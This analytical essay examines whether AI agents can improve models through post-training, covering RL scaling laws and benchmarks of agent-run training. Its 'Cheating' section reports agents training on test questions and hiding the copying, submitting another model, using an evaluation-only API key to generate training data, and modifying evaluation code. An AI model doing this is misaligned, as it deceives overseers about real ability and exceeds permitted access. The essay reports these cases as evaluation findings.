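Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL has used compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the value R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which R has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply R rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 percent, A is 60 percent and B is 2. The model reaches 40 percent at C_mid, 52 percent at twice that compute and about 58 percent at four times, and doubling the compute once more adds less than two points.

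Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test this, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. They measured progress on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, far more than most RL runs behind the pass@k debate. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

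Changing the recipe did raise the limit. In one comparison, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them give slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to this mismatch, which higher precision reduces. Some newer loss functions, the formulas that turn rewards into parameter updates, also gave a much higher limit than a popular older one. Three repeated runs of the final recipe differed in A by about 0.02, so these gains are too large to be noise.

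Other choices mostly affected speed, such as how the team averaged the loss over tokens, normalized rewards, and kept the GPUs busy while rollouts were still in progress. The paper also lists the choice of which problems to repeat as a matter of efficiency, but it shows a higher limit after dropping problems that the model had mastered.

The team then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and undid them one at a time. Most of these runs approached a similar limit. Even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. Several of the improvements apparently fixed the same instability, so a recipe with enough of them didn't need the rest. An agent that started from a flawed recipe could therefore raise the limit quickly at first and then mostly find ways to reach it sooner.

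Three changes still raised the limit for ScaleRL: larger batches, longer answers (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) and a larger model. Runs with longer answers improved more slowly at first but later overtook those with shorter answers. The larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. A loop with a fixed base model can use larger batches and longer answers, but not a larger model.

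*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) applies the same distinction to a wider literature. It lists training data, verifier quality, context and architecture among the factors that can move the limit, and loss design and precision among those that more directly affect efficiency. This grouping fits ScaleRL's first comparisons less well than the results the team got after combining its improvements. Of those first four factors, only architecture is clearly something a post-training loop can't change.

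A is the limit of one recipe on one model with one set of problems, so it is only a lower bound on what that model could reach. It also applies only to problems like those in training. Some small-batch runs kept improving on held-out problems of that kind after they had stopped improving on other benchmarks.

### Can the start of a run reveal its limit?

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on how well anyone can estimate A. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is close to

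R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B.

This part of the curve would look the same if the total gain A − R₀ were twice as large and C_mid were 2^(1/B) times as large. A run that stops early therefore can't show whether the limit is low and nearby or high and further away.

Shen and colleagues ran into this problem in their chess experiments and mostly gave up on estimating the limit. They instead used a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. This law needs less data to fit, but it has no upper limit, so it must stop holding somewhere below 100 percent.

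Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the log-linear and saturating laws. They ran RL on Qwen3-14B-Base twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. In the mathematics-only run, scores kept rising and stayed closer to the log-linear law. In the run with code, scores began to flatten on two mathematics benchmarks, a planning benchmark and the overall average, as the saturating law predicted.

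Both runs started from the same base model, so the flattening can't be a property of the base model alone. Doubling the compute is a short test, though, and individual benchmarks were noisy. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model that chooses among reasoning strategies, both laws approximate the same learning process over a limited range. A good fit to the early part of a run is therefore weak evidence of which law will hold later.

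Post-training results still depend heavily on the base model. In the chess experiments, models that predicted human games better after pretraining also played better after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and later performance was between −0.93 and −0.99, depending on the amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. For their smallest chess model in these RL experiments, the only one with runs long enough to estimate the limit A, A was higher when pretraining loss was lower. Better pretraining seems to raise both the limit on later performance and the rate of improvement, and a loop that never repeats pretraining lacks that source of progress.

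All these curves describe a fixed recipe, but a self-improvement loop changes the recipe. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody knows of a stable law relating post-training compute to performance once the recipe changes.

### Four versions of one small model

Comparing releases that share a base model shows the combined effect of many recipe changes. Alibaba's Qwen team has published Qwen3-4B-Base and three post-trained versions of it. Zhou and colleagues tested all four as reference points for their agents' own attempt at post-training. The tests covered mathematics, logic, code, knowledge, instruction following and multi-step action, and a second suite tested the same abilities with different material.

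| Model | Main suite | Main suite, shorter output limits | Second suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.9 | 16.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, the original release | 73.3 | 58.4 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 80.5 | 56.8 | 63.0 |

The best version scored about 65 points more than the base model. Scores rose from 9 to 63 percent in mathematics, from 10 to 93 percent in logic, and from 0 to 93 percent in multi-step action. Memorised answers can't explain the gain in mathematics, because the score also rose from 4 to about 61 percent on the second suite, which used contests from November 2025 onwards, after the July release.

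Part of the gain takes little effort. A base model may know an answer but fail to give it in the required form, and Oh and colleagues had already shown, using a light harness, how much of a model's ability this can hide. When Zhou and colleagues ran their starter code on the base model with its default settings, the average score rose from 16.1 to 36.4. Scores rose by about 40 points for knowledge and about 50 for multi-step action, while mathematics fell slightly and logic hardly changed. The large gains in reasoning needed much better post-training.

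The original release and the Thinking version also needed enough output tokens to write out long reasoning before answering. The Thinking version fell from first place among the three releases to last when output was limited to 16,384 tokens on mathematics, logic and code, and to 256 tokens per step on the action task. It scored zero on multi-step action because it ran out of tokens before acting. How much post-training improves a model therefore depends on how much compute the user will spend on each answer.

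On the second suite, the score rose by 12.4 points from the original release to the later Thinking version, which used the same pretrained base. This substantial gain gives some idea of what a better post-training recipe can add after a good first attempt. Nothing in these figures suggests that the first round had reached the limit of what post-training could achieve on that base.

But Qwen's developers distilled their small models from larger ones, so the releases show how much reasoning a 4-billion-parameter network can learn from a stronger teacher, not how much it could have learned without one.

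### Twenty times more RL on the same model

Frontier developers rarely disclose which of their models share a base, so OpenAI's increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, for instance, can't be used to work out how much of o3's improvement came from RL. Cursor, which makes a widely used AI code editor, has been more open.

Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Post-training used more compute than pretraining. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both models on two public benchmarks and on CursorBench, whose tasks come from the company's own coding sessions. It also covers Composer 2, which Cursor built on a different model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

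| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

From Composer 1 to Composer 1.5, scores rose by 6 to 9 points, or roughly 5 to 7 points for every tenfold increase in RL compute. The return on compute alone may have been lower, because Cursor also trained Composer 1.5 to summarise its own progress when it ran out of context.

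Digital Applied describes Cursor's internal scores as still climbing, with no sign of a plateau. That is compatible with the saturating curve, which can rise for a long time before it flattens. Another 20-fold increase would take at least 20 times as much compute as pretraining the base model did. Shen and colleagues' chess results suggest that a developer free to choose how to divide its compute would have stopped well before this point and pretrained a better model. They estimated that the best share of total compute for RL was between about 20 and 28 percent for models with 50 to 680 million parameters, although the best share may be different for coding models a thousand times larger.

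Composer 2 improved by more than Composer 1.5 had on two of the three benchmarks, but it isn't a clean test of post-training because Cursor first continued pretraining the base model, Kimi K2.5, on a large body of code. In a smaller experiment with a Qwen coding model, Cursor gave three checkpoints different amounts of this extra pretraining and then the same RL. The checkpoints that predicted code better also earned higher rewards after RL, which agrees with the results from chess.

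The gain over Kimi K2.5 also depends on who measured it. Moonshot reported 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, almost level with Composer 2's 73.7, but Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 at 65.1 in its own harness. The largest gain, 25 points, was on CursorBench, and Cursor had trained Composer 2 in that same harness on similar work. A gain in one area may also not carry over to others. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on the same mathematics problems made both a Qwen and a Gemma model better at mathematics but moved their scores in opposite directions on many other tasks.

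One result from Composer 2 counts against the sharpening view, at a larger scale than academic experiments reach. During RL on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, both the average score and the best-of-K score (the best result in K attempts) kept rising. Cursor takes this as evidence that RL was extending the range of problems the model could solve. But if K was small, the result is also compatible with the pass@k experiments, in which base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with the RL-trained models.

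Composer 2.5 came closer to being a second round of post-training on the same base model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it also followed Composer 2's recipe, which included further pretraining on code, so part of the work would not count as post-training under a strict definition.

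During that run, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to find or create harder ones. The first obstacle was a shortage of useful tasks, and the model could still improve when given new ones. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* similarly reports that SWE-1.6 kept improving with longer training after the company greatly increased its number of RL environments. Neither company reports reaching a limit set by the base model. But even after unusually extensive post-training, Cursor considered a new base model worth the expense. It was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and expected a major leap from it.

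### How fast is post-training improving?

Nobody has a reliable annual rate of progress in post-training. An article in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, which publishes its authors' personal views, lists this rate as a major open problem. To measure it, researchers would need to know how much compute successive models used after pretraining, and developers publish too little of this data to fit a trend.

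The article found only three estimates specific to post-training. The first is from Davidson and colleagues' survey, which the article summarises as gains of 5 to 30 times for individual techniques. The second is a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency from early reasoning models on science and mathematics benchmarks. These two estimates cover the size of particular improvements but not how often they occur. The third is a rate, a threefold gain each year, but Anthropic gave it informally and gave no reasoning for it.

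The author's best guess for all training software, including post-training, is about a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. That figure doesn't measure progress on a fixed base model, because it includes better pretraining. The author also thinks much of the measured progress came from better data and from innovations that help only as training runs get larger. Distillation inflates the figure too, because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used for the teacher. A smaller model can then look far more efficient even if the best model hasn't improved.

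## How well do AI agents do post-training research?

Human teams directed most of the post-training behind the releases from Qwen and Cursor, but AI agents can now do a similar job on a small scale. In several experiments, agents have been good at getting a training recipe to run and fixing it when it fails, but worse at abandoning a recipe that has stopped improving the model.

### Ten hours on one GPU

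*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a narrow version of post-training research. For each task, an agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 GPU, but no starter code, training data or recipe. It must submit a trained model that scores as high as possible on the target benchmark. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 tasks.

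Agents may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the evaluation code or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's score. The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks where the vendors' own post-training brought smaller gains.

In the March 2026 version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, which scored 23.2. The base models scored 7.5, and the vendors' instruction-tuned versions scored 51.1. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, the best agent scored 27.9.

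The score of 7.5 makes the base models look worse than they are, because they often give answers in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt, they score 18.1 without any training. That is only about 5 points below Opus 4.6's March result, and nearly all of the difference comes from one benchmark:

| Benchmark | Base models with examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Vendors' versions |
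|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Python programming | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Science questions | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |

The agent did well at teaching function calling, which means writing a correct call to a software tool. On the other benchmarks, ten hours of its training helped about as much as a better prompt. Rank and colleagues expected scores up to about 30 to be relatively easy to reach, because the model would only need to learn to follow instructions and format its answers. Higher scores would probably require distillation, RL or new methods.

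Agents sometimes beat a model's developer on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But the agent only had to prepare the model for one test, while Google was building a general assistant.

Newer agents have improved on more than function calling. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B-Base, which scores 4.5 before post-training and 44.8 after the vendor's post-training. It scored 36.5 when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained it and 30.8 when Claude Opus 4.8 did. Sol therefore closed 79 percent of the gap to the vendor's version. Opus 4.6 had closed 36 percent in March, but that figure averages over all four base models, so the two are only loosely comparable. Sol's version came fairly close to the vendor's in grade-school mathematics (75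 against 82 percent) but was far behind in creative writing (14 against 49).

### Cheating

Agents have also raised their scores without improving the model's abilities. When Rank and colleagues extended their tests to more agents, an automated audit flagged 23 cases of training on test material or something close to it. Twelve of these came from Opus 4.6, in 84 runs, mostly on the programming benchmark. In one run, it copied benchmark problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to detect. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark and repeated them ten times, with a code comment stating that the aim was to overfit. Kimi K2.5 couldn't get its own training to work and submitted the vendor's instruction-tuned model instead.

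In another case, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had access to an OpenAI key that it was allowed to use only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted that it couldn't use the key to generate training data. After several hours of failed training runs, at about hour seven, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the agent's context by then.

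They also suggest that more capable agents break the rules more often, since the top scorer had the most violations. The evidence is mixed, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had none. But the problem persists in newer models. *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tried Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on some of the same tasks, but went back to Opus 4.6 for its main experiments because the newer models either gave very different results from run to run or contaminated their training data. In some runs, Fable 5 modified the official evaluation interface.

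A self-improvement loop keeps whichever model scores higher, so this kind of cheating could lead it to keep models that have memorised the tests but are no better at research. One defence is to hide the tests from the agents.

### A general assistant in six days

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten frontier models were each asked to post-train the same base model into a general assistant, with the benchmarks hidden. The base model was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The first stage lasted six days, though two of the agents joined about two days late. Each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours on a shared cluster and $300 for its own model calls. The agents knew that hidden tests and human judges would evaluate their models. Huang and colleagues found no training on test sets, and two agents that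 found benchmark questions in their public training data removed them without being told to.

Huang and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark as

100 × (trained model − base model) / (NVIDIA's version − base model),

so 0 means no better than the base model and 100 means level with NVIDIA's own instruction-tuned version. They took the median over 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA's version led the base model by more than 10 points. GPT-6 Astra's model came first with 76, followed by MiniMax M3.1 Flash's with 57. The weakest of the ten scored 32.

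This comparison used NVIDIA's version with its reasoning mode switched off, which made it easier to match. The model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained reasoned at length before answering and scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2026, compared with 21.7 percent for NVIDIA's version.

People also compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and slightly preferred NVIDIA's version to GPT-6 Astra's model. After a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the two had nearly equal ratings of 1,094 and 1,095.

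The amount of compute an agent used had almost no relation to its result. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its model had correctly answered 59 of the 60 questions on a test the agent had written. People still preferred its model to two others whose agents had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each. Because the ten agents also differ in ability, this comparison can't show how much any one of them would gain from more compute. But it suggests many of them couldn't make good use of the compute they had.

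The agents spent a lot of time on engineering. GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on memory errors before it wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times faster. Step 5 Preview couldn't submit its best checkpoint because it had cancelled the job that produced it, and the platform accepted only checkpoints from completed jobs. The base model had never learned to use the token that ends an answer, so every agent had to train it to stop.

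The recipes were also alike. All ten agents began with SFT on public instruction data, and six then ran preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. None of the final models had training that ended with RL against an automatic checker.

### A second round with human votes

Huang and colleagues then gave each agent the questions, answers and votes from its own model's comparisons, which numbered between 213 and 276 per model. The agents had three more days and another 500 GPU-hours to improve their models. This is one of the few experiments in which agents did a second round of post-training on a model they had trained themselves.

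Eight of the ten models narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's version in the style-adjusted human ratings. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, moving from 207 points behind to 35, and its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever", but the model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points without writing longer answers.

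On benchmarks, the typical agent's model closed about 44 percent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version in the first round, and only about 2 percentage points more in the second. GPT-6 Astra's model improved more, from 76 to 87 percent. MiniMax M3.1 Flash's model fell from 57 to 39 percent, largely because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the tests required. It also became much more willing to help with harmful requests.

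The small second gain isn't good evidence that the base model was near its limit, because the agents were working towards human votes, had half as much time and left more than 40 percent of their GPU-hours unused. No group got three more days without the votes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement in ratings came from the feedback.

### Four agents working as a team

Zhou and colleagues set up their 104-hour campaign on Qwen3-4B-Base to remove most of the engineering work. Their system, Athanor, ran the agents' training jobs, checked public data for overlap with the tests, and scored each checkpoint where the agents couldn't interfere. Each of the four Claude Opus 5.5 agents had eight GPUs and a one-sentence instruction to get the highest possible average score, with no target or method specified.

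The agents also didn't know about the second test suite, on which their training raised the score from 9.2 to 48.2, about level with the vendor's instruction-tuned version. The agents had therefore not just tuned their model to the questions they could see. But the similar averages hide some large differences:

| Ability | Agents' model, main suite | Vendor's version, main suite | Agents' model, second suite | Vendor's version, second suite |
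|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.4 | 44.2 | 33.3 | 42.5 |
| Logic | 63.0 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 77.7 |
| Code | 51.1 | 45.1 | 37.9 | 33.6 |
| Knowledge | 70.4 | 64.1 | 43.3 | 36.5 |
| Instruction following | 85.2 | 84.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Multi-step action | 95.6 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Average | 67.3 | 66.5 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The multi-step tasks are household chores in a text-based simulation, and the agents had fine-tuned their model on recordings of experts doing such chores. Without those tasks, the agents' model would score slightly lower than the vendor's on both suites. It is clearly worse than the vendor's model at logic and mathematics, which are probably more relevant to research.

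The campaign cost about $11,800, of which $10,800 was for GPU time at rental prices and $1,074 was for the agents' inference. The agents spent about 4 percent of their time reasoning and 87 percent waiting for jobs to finish.

### The four stages of the recipe

Each of the four agents did some of the final model's training. The scores below come from tests with the shorter output limits used during the campaign. Under those limits, the final model scored 66.1 and the vendor's version scored 66.4.

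1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** In the first hour, each agent put together 300,000 to 600,000 examples covering all six abilities. It then trained the base model on them once. The best of the final model's ancestors at this stage scored 49.7.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The agents ran GRPO with rewards from automatic checks. With a change that one of them made to the rollouts, this brought the score to 61.7.
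3. **Merging.** The agents averaged the parameters of several trained models, which brought the score to 65.5.
4. **Self-distillation.** They sampled four answers to each training problem from the merged model, kept the shortest correct one, and fine-tuned the model on the results. Averaging several models trained this way gave the final 66.1.

Merging works because models that start from the same base and learn different things can often share their gains. In this campaign, averaging two equally strong RL models from different agents gained two to three points. The agents also moved the merged model further in the direction that training had already taken it:

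new parameters = base + f × (merged − base),

with f between 1.2 and 1.3. This improved logic at the expense of some knowledge.

Every stage used a known method, and Athanor's starter code already included SFT, GRPO and merging. The agents' contribution was to choose the data, order and combine the stages, and fix what went wrong.

### How one agent fixed the repetition loops

The best example of a fix came from Agent 3, whose model often failed to finish its answers after SFT. On five of the six tasks, the evaluator used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token. A model decoded this way can start repeating a passage and continue until it runs out of tokens. Agent 3 read the unfinished answers and found that 238 of 292 in logic and 331 of 351 in code had ended in such a loop.

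It first tried ordinary GRPO and stopped after 25 steps because the loops were as common as before. GRPO samples its rollouts with some randomness, and the model rarely looped under those conditions, so the rollouts contained too few loops for RL to discourage them.

Agent 3 then rewrote the rollout code so that each rollout had a one-in-four chance of greedy decoding. Suppose two of eight rollouts are greedy, and both get stuck in a loop and receive no reward. If three of the other six are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The looping rollouts score about −0.8 and the correct ones about +1.3, so training makes looping less likely.

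After 20 steps, loops on a small validation set had fallen from 86 to 18. A full evaluation after 40 steps gave 57.3, up from 49.7. Agent 3 described the problem and the solution in the shared notes, and all four agents were using the change within six hours.

This was good research, since the agent traced a low score to a specific cause, found out why the obvious remedy failed and designed a better one. The size of the gain is less certain, because Agent 3 rebuilt its set of training problems at the same time. Some of the gain also probably depends on greedy decoding, since the old model would have looped less if the evaluator had sampled its answers. The finished model's score of 67.3 on the main suite doesn't depend on greedy decoding, because it comes from a later test that used sampling for every model.

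### Why progress slowed after the first day

The best score reached about 60 within a day, at a cost of roughly $2,400. The best single result rose by about seven points over the remaining three days. Going from about 60 to the final model's 66.1 cost around $8,000.

Zhou and colleagues trace the slowdown mainly to the choice of data in the first hour, when all four agents built on the same corpus of reasoning traces. The agents could choose from 447 public datasets but looked at only 43 and used 27. They never ran a controlled comparison of data sources. In the last two days, no new training data went into the final model, and its gains came from merging and self-distillation.

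Merging and self-distillation could both add less as the campaign went on. Merging combines what different models have learned, but by the last day every new checkpoint already contained training by all four agents. Self-distillation is a form of sharpening, so it can't supply a method that the model never uses.

The agents did notice the lack of variety. At hour 36, Agent 3 wrote that every model on the team came from the same corpus, and it trained a new one from the base model on other data. The new model stayed near 55 points while the team's best was near 62, and merging the two made the best model worse at logic. Agent 3 abandoned it, and the team abandoned a second alternative for similar reasons. But each alternative got only one round of experiments, while four agents had worked on the main line. The other data may have been worse, or may just have needed more development.

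Errors in the data may also have held the model back. The agents were good at spotting examples that were too long, badly formatted or impossible to score, but they rarely checked whether the answers were right. One agent noticed that some answers looked wrong and planned a filter but never ran it.

Small gains were also hard to recognise. Of 23 strong checkpoints that the agents evaluated more than once, 19 scored higher the first time than on average afterwards, because the agents tended to pick out lucky results. When most improvements are worth about a point, an agent needs several evaluations, which took about 26 minutes each, to tell a real one from noise.

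### Do agents know when to change strategy?

Lim and colleagues looked for the same tendency to settle on one recipe in 1,338 PostTrainBench runs by earlier agents. They defined a strategy as a combination of a training algorithm, a kind of data source and a sequence of stages. Changing the learning rate or fixing a bug counted as better execution of the same strategy. The agents changed strategy in only 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive training runs, or 2.1 percent.

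The first choice of training method also depended more on the agent than on the task. For every combination of base model and benchmark, Claude Code usually began by fine-tuning all of the model's parameters, while Codex usually began by training a small set of added parameters.

The definition misses some important changes. It has only three categories of data source: curated, self-generated and mixed. An agent that replaced one public corpus with a completely different one would therefore count as keeping its strategy, even though this choice seems to have mattered most in Zhou and colleagues' campaign. Lim and colleagues could identify the data source for fewer than half of the supervised runs they labelled. For both reasons, the true rate of change is probably higher than 2.1 percent.

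To find out what was holding the agents back, Lim and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 more help on three benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The help consisted of a journal of past experiments, a library of practical advice and a second agent that analysed each checkpoint. The share of the gap to the vendor's version that the agent closed rose from 49 to 75 percent. But in the three runs they examined closely, it followed all 22 suggestions about execution and none of the 21 about strategy. On the programming benchmark, the second agent recommended RL after 11 of 14 evaluations. The main agent wrote the RL scripts, never launched them, and trained 14 versions with SFT. (The 21 suggestions are mostly a few ideas repeated, so they are weaker evidence than the number implies.)

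In the last experiment, they resumed one completed run for each benchmark from the middle in two ways. In one, they told the agent to reconsider its strategy. In the other, they told it to switch to a particular alternative that included RL.

| Benchmark | Original run | Told to reconsider | Told to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 47.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Python programming | 52.0% | 31.7% | 62.8% |
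| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

The agent stayed with SFT every time it was told to reconsider. When told to switch, it carried out the new strategy competently and gained up to 17.4 points in the same remaining time. Lim and colleagues conclude that the agent has the skill to change course but doesn't decide to do so on its own.

The gains are less impressive than they look. Lim and colleagues chose when to intervene and what to switch to after seeing how each run turned out. The original runs were also unusually poor. Other runs with the same extra help averaged 77.3 percent in grade-school mathematics and 62.8 percent in programming, so the instruction to switch brought one weak run up to the usual level and left another below it. The experiment shows that a better result was possible from the same checkpoint, but not that a human who knew only what the agent knew would have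 found it.

The tendency may also be weaker in newer agents, or when they have more time. Zhou and colleagues' agents went from SFT to RL to merging to self-distillation without any research advice, which would count as several changes of strategy. But they had 104 hours, while the PostTrainBench agents had ten. If one training run takes most of the available time, it can be sensible to keep improving a recipe that works. Agents don't always use extra time, however. When Rank and colleagues offered 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth.

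### What the experiments leave untested

In all of these experiments, a strong model trained a much weaker one, so none of them showed a model improving itself, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge of their own work. None of the main benchmarks measured whether the trained model had become better at designing training recipes. A frontier model may be able to improve itself as easily as Claude improved Qwen3-4B-Base, but these experiments didn't test that.

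One way to pass on research skill is to train models for it directly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many post-training tasks and records agents working on them, so that a model can learn from the records. Zhou and colleagues suggest using the records of their own campaign in the same way. In principle, post-training could then improve a model's skill at recipe design, as it does other skills.

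The agents also had indirect help from stronger models, which a frontier model would not have. This help included the distilled reasoning traces in Zhou and colleagues' campaign and some of the data in Tülu 3, the collection that agents in RSI Arena used most often.

Finally, the agents were trying to reach a level that human teams had already reached with the same base models. There was good reason to expect that a good recipe existed, and much of what the agents needed was in published papers and public datasets. Zhou and colleagues' agents could also see the score of the vendor's release. A frontier model trying to improve on itself would have no earlier result to show how much further post-training could take it, and it might need unpublished methods.

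### Was the limit in the search or in the base model?

If the agents' progress slowed because they searched badly, better agents should get further with the same base model. Self-improvement would therefore ease this limit, whereas a limit in the base model would remain however good the agents became.

For the models in these experiments, there is strong evidence that the agents' search fell short of what the base model could support. The vendor's best reasoning release of Qwen3-4B scores about 13 points higher than the agents' model on the main suite and 15 points higher on the second. Results also vary widely between agents that start from the same base model. In RSI Arena, agents closed between 32 and 76 percent of the gap to NVIDIA's version. In *TrainExplorer*, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 94 percent on function calling and 14 percent on creative writing after GPT-5.6 Sol trained it, compared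 with 47 and 37 percent after Opus 4.8 did. Each agent therefore fell short of the base model's limit on at least one of the two benchmarks.

But the vendor's reasoning release doesn't show how far a better search could have gone under Zhou and colleagues' rules, because the vendor could distil from its own larger models. The agents may have been limited by their data rather than their search, which would also explain why progress slowed once they stopped adding new data. A frontier developer could face the same limit even with excellent research agents, unless its models can produce useful training data.

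Repeating the campaign with independent teams would help separate these explanations. Zhou and colleagues' four agents shared their work and were copies of the same model, so their similar final scores count as a single result. Several teams could start from the same base model, each using a different model as its researcher and a different corpus for its first round of SFT. If the teams levelled off at very different scores, the search or the choice of data would be responsible. If they levelled off at about the same score, running the same recipes on a stronger base model of the same size would show whether the base model was limiting their scores.

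## Where would the loop get tasks and reliable rewards?

A post-training loop can stall well below its base model's limit if it runs out of useful tasks or can't score attempts correctly. This problem doesn't arise in the arithmetic example, because a few lines of code can generate endless multiplication problems and check every answer. Most work, including parts of AI research, has no comparable way to generate tasks and check answers.

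### What an RL environment contains

Developers package RL tasks in environments. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that build environments for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). An environment determines which actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and what those actions affect, such as a file system or a simulated application. Each task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result.

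In a coding environment, for example, the model might get a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests after the model tries to fix it. In a replica of Airbnb, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one.

The tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model, since the model learns nothing from GRPO when every rollout gets the same score. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. Once the success rate reaches about 70 percent, a developer may replace the task with a harder one, so a model that improves quickly uses up its tasks quickly.

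Barber and Denain collected these rough prices:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Replica of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |

The last figure is an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that sells environments. If it is about right, training on a task costs more than buying it, so a cheap but faulty task wastes more money in training than it saves on the purchase. Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's spending on research computing is projected to be about $19 billion in 2026.

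Interviewees described quality control as the bottleneck. They could find experts to write tasks but had trouble managing them and checking their work. Graders also needed many rounds of revision, because models find ways to pass without doing the task. On a coding task, a model might look up the solution online or read a later version of the project that already contains the fix.

### How much of this can agents build?

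Agents can already do much of the engineering. Language models grade some tasks against a written rubric, and the system behind RSI-Dojo generates whole post-training tasks. But a researcher at one AI developer told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to write website replicas that turn out buggy and useless for training. Coding agents have improved since those interviews, so this weakness may not last.

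Choosing what to test may be harder to automate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is close to designing RL tasks. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even an agent that can build any environment a researcher describes can't keep the loop supplied unless it can also identify which environments would teach the model something.

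### Why AI research might supply its own data

Forethought argued in 2026 that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but wouldn't prevent it, mainly because an AI company has full access to the work it wants AI to do. If agents are bad at debugging training runs, for instance, the company can study their failures, have other agents spend a long time preparing better demonstrations, and turn the failures into new tests and environments. Human experts can help until AI surpasses them.

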